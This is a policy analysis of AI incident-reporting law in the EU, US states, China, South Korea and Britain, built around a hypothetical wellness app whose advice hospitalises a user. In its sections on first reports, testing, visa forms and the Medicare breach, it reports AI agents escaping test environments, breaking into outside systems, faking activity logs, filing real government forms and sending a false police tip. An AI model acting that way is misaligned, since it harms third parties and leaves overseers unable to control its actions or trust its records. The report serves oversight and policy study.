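Only the duty on model providers is fully in effect. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Amendments published on 24 July and in force three days later deferred both dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the covered products, a delay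 of 12 months.

The delay probably applies to Articles 72 and 73 in practice, even though they are in a different chapter of the Act from most of the high-risk requirements. The two articles bind only the makers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Even after the new dates, the reporting duty will not cover many products at first, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design.

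Firms preparing for Article 73 also lack final guidance, which the Act required the Commission to issue by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, and the consultation closed on 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The missing guidance does little harm yet because the duty itself has been postponed, but a firm designing its logs now can't be sure which details the authorities will want.

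According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*, the Omnibus also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office could then supervise the product and, if the model is powerful enough, also receive reports about the model. By contrast, the maker of an independent health app would report to a national authority, while the model provider would report to the AI Office.

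### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Article 55 leaves most of the practical details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. If the provider of a systemic-risk model signs, it can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act; otherwise, it must show this another way.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the Code. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose open-weight models many downstream firms use, were not on that list. Article 55 still binds any of these companies that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, but they haven't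 promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information after release about what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have. Signatories must consider a list of methods, none of them compulsory, that includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, regular talks with affected groups, searches of public forums and code repositories, and logging that protects users' privacy. A signatory that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products. The measure does not require this for products that other firms build, so a provider could comply while learning far more about its own chatbot than about a customer's health app.

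The same measure requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning, where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use these less restricted versions to find out whether the base model has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Models that are at least as safe as one the provider has already assessed are exempt.

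Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. A provider can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These promises are an improvement on depending on each company's goodwill, but they do not bind the makers of products built on the model.

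**Finding incidents.** Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also help downstream firms, users and others report serious incidents, to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. A model provider could therefore find an entry that names its model in the AI Incident Database and report the incident to a regulator, even though the database has no official role.

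Under Measure 9.2, the provider's incident report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider later adds a root cause analysis, including the relevant inputs and outputs, and any connected patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. It must note any missing information. The model's name is therefore a basic field, as it is in the template by Sidhu and colleagues, but there is no field for the downstream product, so the provider would have to mention it in the chain of events.

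Measure 9.3 specifies "without undue delay" in days. Its deadlines for a first report largely match the maximum time limits in Article 73.

| What the incident led to | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

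Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the maker of the high-risk product, or in some cases the organisation using it, becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the Code, it runs from when the model provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider that reads about a death in a newspaper may therefore have no deadline until it learns that its model was involved.

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It may combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period. A combined report would help with a fault spread across many products, because it could give the AI Office cases from a tutoring app, a health app and a toy together, which no single app firm has. It would include only the cases the provider had heard about.

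Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It does not require them to store ordinary conversations for longer, so a provider that had already deleted a chat would have to keep the complaint about it for five years without the transcript.

### A wellness app that puts someone in hospital

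Suppose a wellness app runs on a systemic-risk model from a provider that has signed the Code. On 2 October 2028, after the postponed rules have started, a user follows the app's advice to stop taking a heart medicine and is hospitalized. The user's sister complains to the app firm on 9 October. The firm finds the advice in its logs and tells the model provider on 30 October.

The app firm's duties depend on whether its product is high-risk, and most wellness apps probably won't be. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness, but generally not if the maker sells it for lifestyle and wellbeing. An app that judges users' emotions from their faces or voices would be high-risk for a different reason, because emotion recognition is on the Act's list. Assuming that the design is new enough for the rules to apply, the possibilities are:

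| Kind of app | The app firm's report about the hospital stay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wellness chatbot | None under the AI Act |
| App that also recognises emotions from faces or voices | To the market surveillance authority, by 24 October at the latest |
| App that is a high-risk medical device | To the medical device authority under the rules for devices, normally within 15 days, or 10 if the decline in health was serious and unanticipated |

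To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 limits Article 73 reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The injury in the third row is therefore reported through the existing medical system, which may not require the report to name the base model.

In the second row, 24 October is the latest date the firm may report. It must report as soon as it establishes that the app caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must also tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This protects evidence that a quick rewrite of the app's instructions might destroy. The Act puts no equivalent restriction on the model provider, which could withdraw the model version while the app firm was still investigating.

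The model provider's duty under Article 55 applies whether or not the app is high-risk. Under the Code, the provider's reporting period starts on 30 October, when it learns that its model was involved, so its first report is due by 14 November. A report on that date would be on time, even though it would come 43 days after the user went into hospital. If the app firm says nothing and no journalist reports the case, the reporting period may never start.

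A provider might also dispute whether one hospital stay is serious enough to report. Article 55 is part of a set of duties about systemic risks, which are large-scale by definition, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The law is probably better read as requiring a report, because the definition refers to serious harm to "a person's health", in the singular, and the Code gives such harm its own deadline. But the text does not plainly rule out the view that one hospital stay is too minor, and no court has settled the question.

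The app firm does not have to tell the model provider about an incident under any of the four articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, that might seem to require it.

Article 25 makes a firm responsible as the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It also requires a written agreement between that firm and the suppliers of its components, including base models. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. The article does not oblige the firm to send incident reports to its suppliers. The companies could add a clause requiring this, but the article applies only to high-risk products.

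Article 26 requires "deployers", meaning organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to report a serious incident immediately, first to the system's provider. If a clinic had offered the emotion-reading app to its patients, the clinic would have to tell the app firm. A person using the app privately is not a deployer and has no such duty.

Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream firms documentation about a model's abilities and limits, so here too information passes from the model provider to the app firm. Article 89 gives downstream firms the right to complain to the AI Office, but the complaint must allege that a model provider has broken the rules. An app firm with one unexplained bad answer may be unable to do that.

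The app firm can still choose to report. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The model provider's contract may also require the app firm to report serious harm. But an app firm that reports invites questions about its own instructions and filters, and it may lose access to the model, as FoloToy did. Many firms will find it easier to fix the app and move on. A short rule requiring app firms to tell the model provider about any serious incident, whether or not the product is high-risk, would close the gap with little extra work, since the firm would need to send only the time, the model version and what happened.

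### The first reports and requests

The first prominent tests of Article 55 did not involve downstream products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but officials in California said the incident did not meet their state's threshold.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier incident, from May, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office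 knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no official incident report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

Soares says the Act required the missing RubyGems report. Euractiv suggests only that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, it is hard to say which of the four kinds of damage occurred, and the narrow reading is defensible. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, and whether OpenAI had to report it depends on its consequences. Either way, the AI Office would have learned more from a report than from the researchers' website four months later. OpenAI announced a new internal framework for faster incident reporting that same week.

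The Commission had also begun questioning companies itself. Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor the use of their models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. The answers on monitoring could show how much providers know about products other firms have built, if the Commission asks about those products and publishes any of the answers.

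In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents that summer. The Anthropic case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews's account as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a month later the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Incident reports had probably not given the AI Office a complete picture, since it had to ask how many incidents there were.

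*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking the rules, but it has not found that either company did so.

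### Incidents that begin in testing

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. A Commission official described a narrower position to Euronews, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews says the Commission compares this to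 a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act plainly excludes development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, makes a related point to Soares, that the Act regulates products and its concepts, such as placing something on the market, fit poorly when an unreleased model reaches a real company's computers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues, by contrast, that the Act may cover some models their makers never release publicly.

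The Commission's position better serves the purpose of incident reporting. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the damage is the same whether or not the model was on sale, and a reporting duty that began only at release would miss some of the most informative failures. But Scannell's reading is closer to the exemption's wording, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to argue for it in court.

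Even on the Commission's own account, whether an incident is reported could depend on luck. An agent that broke into a firm with no European customers might not affect the EU market. If a monitor stopped the agent after it escaped but before it did any damage, the incident would be a near miss, which the definition excludes. In both cases, the model and the failed safeguard could be the same as in the Hugging Face break-in. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches helps, but the Act's definition doesn't mention such breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in counts only if it led to one of the four listed kinds of damage.

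GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation, even of a case as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, or require developers to routinely share lessons with others. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would help most with failures inside model developers' own laboratories. None of the brief's seven main recommendations would require the wellness app's maker to tell its model provider that a user was in hospital.

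## Reporting rules in the United States and other countries

Compulsory reporting also exists outside the EU. China has required some reports from AI services since 2023. California's AI incident law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. These three state laws are mainly about catastrophes, and few harms from downstream products come close to their thresholds. If the wellness app's user had lived in California, for example, the state's law would not have required the app firm or the model provider to report the hospital stay.

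### What California developers must report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are firms that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
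- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

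The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through the portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Starting in 2027, it must produce an anonymized annual summary for the legislature and the governor.

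The hospital stay fits none of the four categories. Even if the same model had given the same advice through six apps and put 60 people in hospital, that wouldn't qualify, because the injuries didn't arise from a single incident and bad medical advice isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. The app firms would have no duty to report in any case, because the computing threshold refers to what a firm has itself used or intends to use, and a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model stays below it.

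Even a report that the law requires may be of little use for attribution. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to identify the model, its version or the product in which the harm occurred, though the office could add fields for them.

Legislators considered a wider duty but narrowed a provision on hacking to cover only physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a broader definition, which includes model theft that leads only to property damage.

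The threshold is high even for failures inside a developer's own laboratory. At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. It requires that the agents deceived OpenAI, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue, but the increase in catastrophic risk is still doubtful. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often can't judge such conditions without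 the details that a report is supposed to provide.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair point about an emergency agency's workload, but a lack of news about reports could mean either that nothing reportable has happened or that developers are not reporting, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and no summary is due yet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators.

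The state also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how well the company responded to what it knew. The state could use discovery to get evidence about that response, but much too late for it to serve as a warning.

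### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The replacement copies much of California's law, including its definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition and, like New York's law, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

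| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
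| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

The New York office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It was still hiring in the autumn of 2026, when *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment. The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

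A 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred makes it harder to delay reporting until an internal investigation ends, but it doesn't expand the kinds of harm that must be reported. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers.

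DIGIT can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, an advantage over its Californian counterpart. It could use that power to require every report to name the model version and the downstream product. It probably couldn't require app firms to report, because the Act itself defines who must do so.

A model provider may also want to argue that a downstream firm caused the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, expected developers to be able to separate what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The amended Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Such a claim would help an investigator if it named the app firm and described that firm's instructions and tools, but the Act does not require those details.

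### The case for reaching beyond frontier models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their October memo on New York's law. They mainly object to the law's computing threshold, because the amount of computing that went into a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it might do. They would instead base the rules on how independently the agent works, where it runs and which tools it has, which also affect what it can do. For example, a small model that summarises meeting minutes could do far more damage if someone connected it to a payroll system.

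They also argue that duties should extend along the whole supply chain, because the makers of open-weight models can't observe most incidents. In one of their examples, a June 2026 demonstration, University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models running locally to power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a similar worm built on a model below the threshold, the RAISE Act wouldn't require any developer to report it. Nor would it require a report from the owners of the infected computers, who would have the evidence.

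In the findings of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed. For now, SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the law's threshold for frontier models. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027, and it invites public comments through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Changing those definitions could extend the law to more model developers, but it would still not cover firms that only build apps.

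Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An agent's own account of a failure is therefore weak evidence, and investigators need records that the agent couldn't alter. They also call for standards for reports and for the analysis that follows an incident, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Their summary of the RAISE Act mentions a cost threshold and regular audits that are not in the amended Act, but this doesn't weaken their argument about who should report.

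A wider reporting duty would be harder to limit. The UK AI Security Institute's study of public registries found that tools that let agents take actions are already popular, so a rule covering every agent that can act would apply to many small firms and hobbyists, some of whom would never hear of it. Matias and Zhang's three criteria would have to exclude most of these firms and hobbyists but still cover an agent with access to a payroll system, and nobody has yet shown how to write such a rule.

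### Rules for the maker of the product

Other American laws apply to the firm that offers a product, regardless of who built the model inside it. California's Senate Bill 243, also in force since January 2026, covers operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. These operators include downstream firms that run such apps on another company's model.

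From July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The operator must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It does not have to name the base model or describe any individual death.

The number of referrals could easily mislead. Suppose two apps each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One app refers 900 of them to a crisis service, and the other notices and refers only 300. The second app might look safer because it reported a third as many referrals, although it missed 700 people. A firm that improved its detection would report more referrals. The reports will be more informative if the office can compare them with the total number of users and with independent tests of how often each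 chatbot recognises a crisis.

Medical devices come under older and stricter rules. A manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. If an AI dosing tool recommends ten times the right amount and a nurse notices before anyone is hurt, the manufacturer may still have to report the error, even though it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

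Hospitals must also report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The manufacturer therefore receives evidence from the place where the harm happened, which most rules on AI don't require. The FDA's rules don't require these reports to reach the supplier of a base model, so the device maker would decide whether to pass them on. The rules also don't apply to products outside the legal definition of a medical device, including many wellness apps.

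The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees toys such as the Kumma bear. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. A bear that explains to a child how to light a match might meet that standard, but the law was written with physical faults such as loose magnets in mind, and a company could argue that what a toy says is not a defect. Parents can report to the commission's public database, SaferProducts.gov, and the commission forwards their reports to the manufacturer. A complaint about the bear would therefore have reached FoloToy, but not necessarily OpenAI or Mistral.

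### Visa forms and the federal response

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model under test submitted real forms to the US government. The model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

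The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents.

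At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no U.S. federal law that clearly required companies to report AI agents that break out of their limits. Companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the controls its operator set. Unlike most of the categories in the state laws, this definition doesn't require injury, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The document defines near misses separately, and developers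 can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

The visa applications look like a clear case. Nobody told the model to leave the practice environment, and the consequences were slight. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instruction, such as one hidden in a web page the agent reads. This helps analysts separate two different failures, but a company may need a long investigation to establish which one occurred.

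The agencies also recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen controls before restarting the system. Downstream firms could benefit from adopting much of this advice. However, the practices concern training and evaluation, so they would do little for the user of the wellness app. The app gave a dangerous answer while responding to a question as its maker intended, and it had not escaped any controls.

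Congress could still replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill discussed in the July 2026 post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would override state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would still allow state laws on deployers and the protection of minors, which might spare some of California's companion-chatbot rules. The post warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, its ban on state rules could remain in force. Developers would then have neither the federal duties nor the state duties the bill overrides.

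### When the affected party finds out

The people affected by an incident may learn of it long after the developer does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

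A 72-hour deadline could have removed most of that month, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the breach. Hoefer also describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard in early October. Faster reporting rules would have made little difference because nearly all of the delay came before the company knew. Better monitoring of the test might have caught the message the same day.

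The state laws would not have ensured that Australia was told about the breach either. The breach did not clearly meet their definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it had, OpenAI's report would have gone to a state office. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the system that an agent attacked. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office.

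Australia at least had a portal with an identifiable owner. If a provider found that its model had been giving dangerous advice through a customer's app, people who had followed the advice would learn of the problem only if the provider told the app firm and that firm then searched its records for everyone who had received the same answer.

### China, South Korea and Britain

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom |
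|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Firms offering such services to the public, including through an API | Illegal content and users' illegal activities | The relevant authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (November 2025) | Organisations that run networks | Larger cybersecurity incidents, within four hours for most operators | Usually the provincial internet regulator |
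| South Korea, AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Results of their work on identifying and reducing risks and managing incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Britain, medical device rules (June 2025) | Device manufacturers | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The medicines and devices regulator |

China's 2023 measures come closest to covering the whole supply chain. They apply based on the service a firm offers rather than the size of its model, so both an app firm and the company supplying its model through an API can have duties. A firm that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Firms must also run a channel for public complaints.

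But the reporting requirement applies to illegal content, and the measures put political content high on the list of what services may not generate. A chatbot's criticism of the state may count as illegal content, but it is less clear that recommending the wrong dose of a heart medicine would. The number of reports would therefore be a poor measure of injuries even if the authorities published it.

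China's newer cybersecurity measures require whoever runs the affected network to report an incident. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital might have to report the break-in within hours, even if it did not know that an agent was responsible. This avoids relying on the agent's developer to report the incident, though the hospital's report might not identify the model. A December 2025 Chinese draft on humanlike companion services proposed that staff take over a conversation when a user talks of suicide and notify a guardian or emergency contact. That person could then act at once, without waiting for a regulator to notice a pattern.

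South Korea's Act distinguishes firms that develop AI from firms that use it to offer products, which is necessary for tracing a fault from a product to its base model. However, its reporting duty falls on the developers of the largest models, who must set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents and submit the results of their risk work to the ministry. This duty does not require them to report each injury by a deadline, so the ministry could learn that a developer has a sound procedure without learning that a particular patient was harmed.

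Britain appears to have no general law requiring AI companies to report incidents. Its medical device rules cover AI products that qualify as devices, and patients and doctors can report problems with those devices through the Yellow Card scheme. A patient harmed by bad advice from a diagnostic app could use the scheme, but someone harmed by the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot would probably have to complain to the company.

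## Which institutions collect reports and act on them

In Britain, a patient can report a faulty diagnostic app to the medicines regulator, and a parent can complain to the maker of a tutoring app, but nobody appears to be responsible for checking whether the two apps use the same base model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed six kinds of institution that could do this kind of work.

| Institution | Power over companies | Expertise | Data it can get | Independence |
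|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI regulator | Can demand evidence, order changes and impose fines | AI models; less on medicine or toys | Mostly model providers' records | Separate from companies, exposed to politics |
| Sector regulators | Can often recall products | Injuries in their own field; uneven on AI | Reports from product makers, doctors and users | Usually well established |
| AI safety institutes | Usually none | Testing models | What companies agree to share | Limited by the need for companies' goodwill |
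| Investigation board | Could demand evidence but not punish | Would have to recruit it | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, if separate from the regulator |
| Industry or non-profit body | Only what members accept | Varies | Members' reports or public sources | Depends on who pays |
| OECD | None | Common definitions and statistics | News and governments' data | Answers to its member governments |

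### Comparing the institutions

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a dedicated AI regulator. It can demand documents, examine models, order providers to reduce a risk and fine those that break the rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* argues that the United States needs a similar body, possibly a new agency, to work alongside its sector regulators.

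The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has other disputes with the American government. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The AI Act created a panel of independent scientists who can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that they can't compel access to a model or require anyone to act on their findings.

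Sector regulators know the usual injury rate in their field, and many can take a product off the market. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collate reports of AI incidents from these regulators and consider an ombudsman to whom citizens could report AI harms. However, each regulator may collect different information. American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, and Dixon and Frase say this made it difficult to build a national dataset. Their hybrid scheme for CSET would therefore set minimum requirements for all reports, which each agency could adapt. If those requirements included the base model and version, a medical regulator and a toy regulator could discover that they were investigating the same fault.

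AI safety institutes have the technical staff that many regulators lack. The UK's AI Security Institute hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying more than government usually does. Stein and colleagues propose extending the institutes' voluntary testing agreements with developers to cover data gathered after release. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when a company refuses to give the British institute access to a model before release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public. The institute's remit has also narrowed towards national security, so a wellness app's bad advice might fall outside it. An institute like this would be most useful doing technical analysis for a regulator that has the power to demand evidence.

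Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as transport safety boards investigate crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis to argue for keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Stein and colleagues add that transport boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. A board's findings probably help most where somebody has the money and authority to act on them. A board would be the wrong body to read thousands of complaints, because each investigation takes so much work.

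Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose participants include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so it would leave out most harms from a health app.

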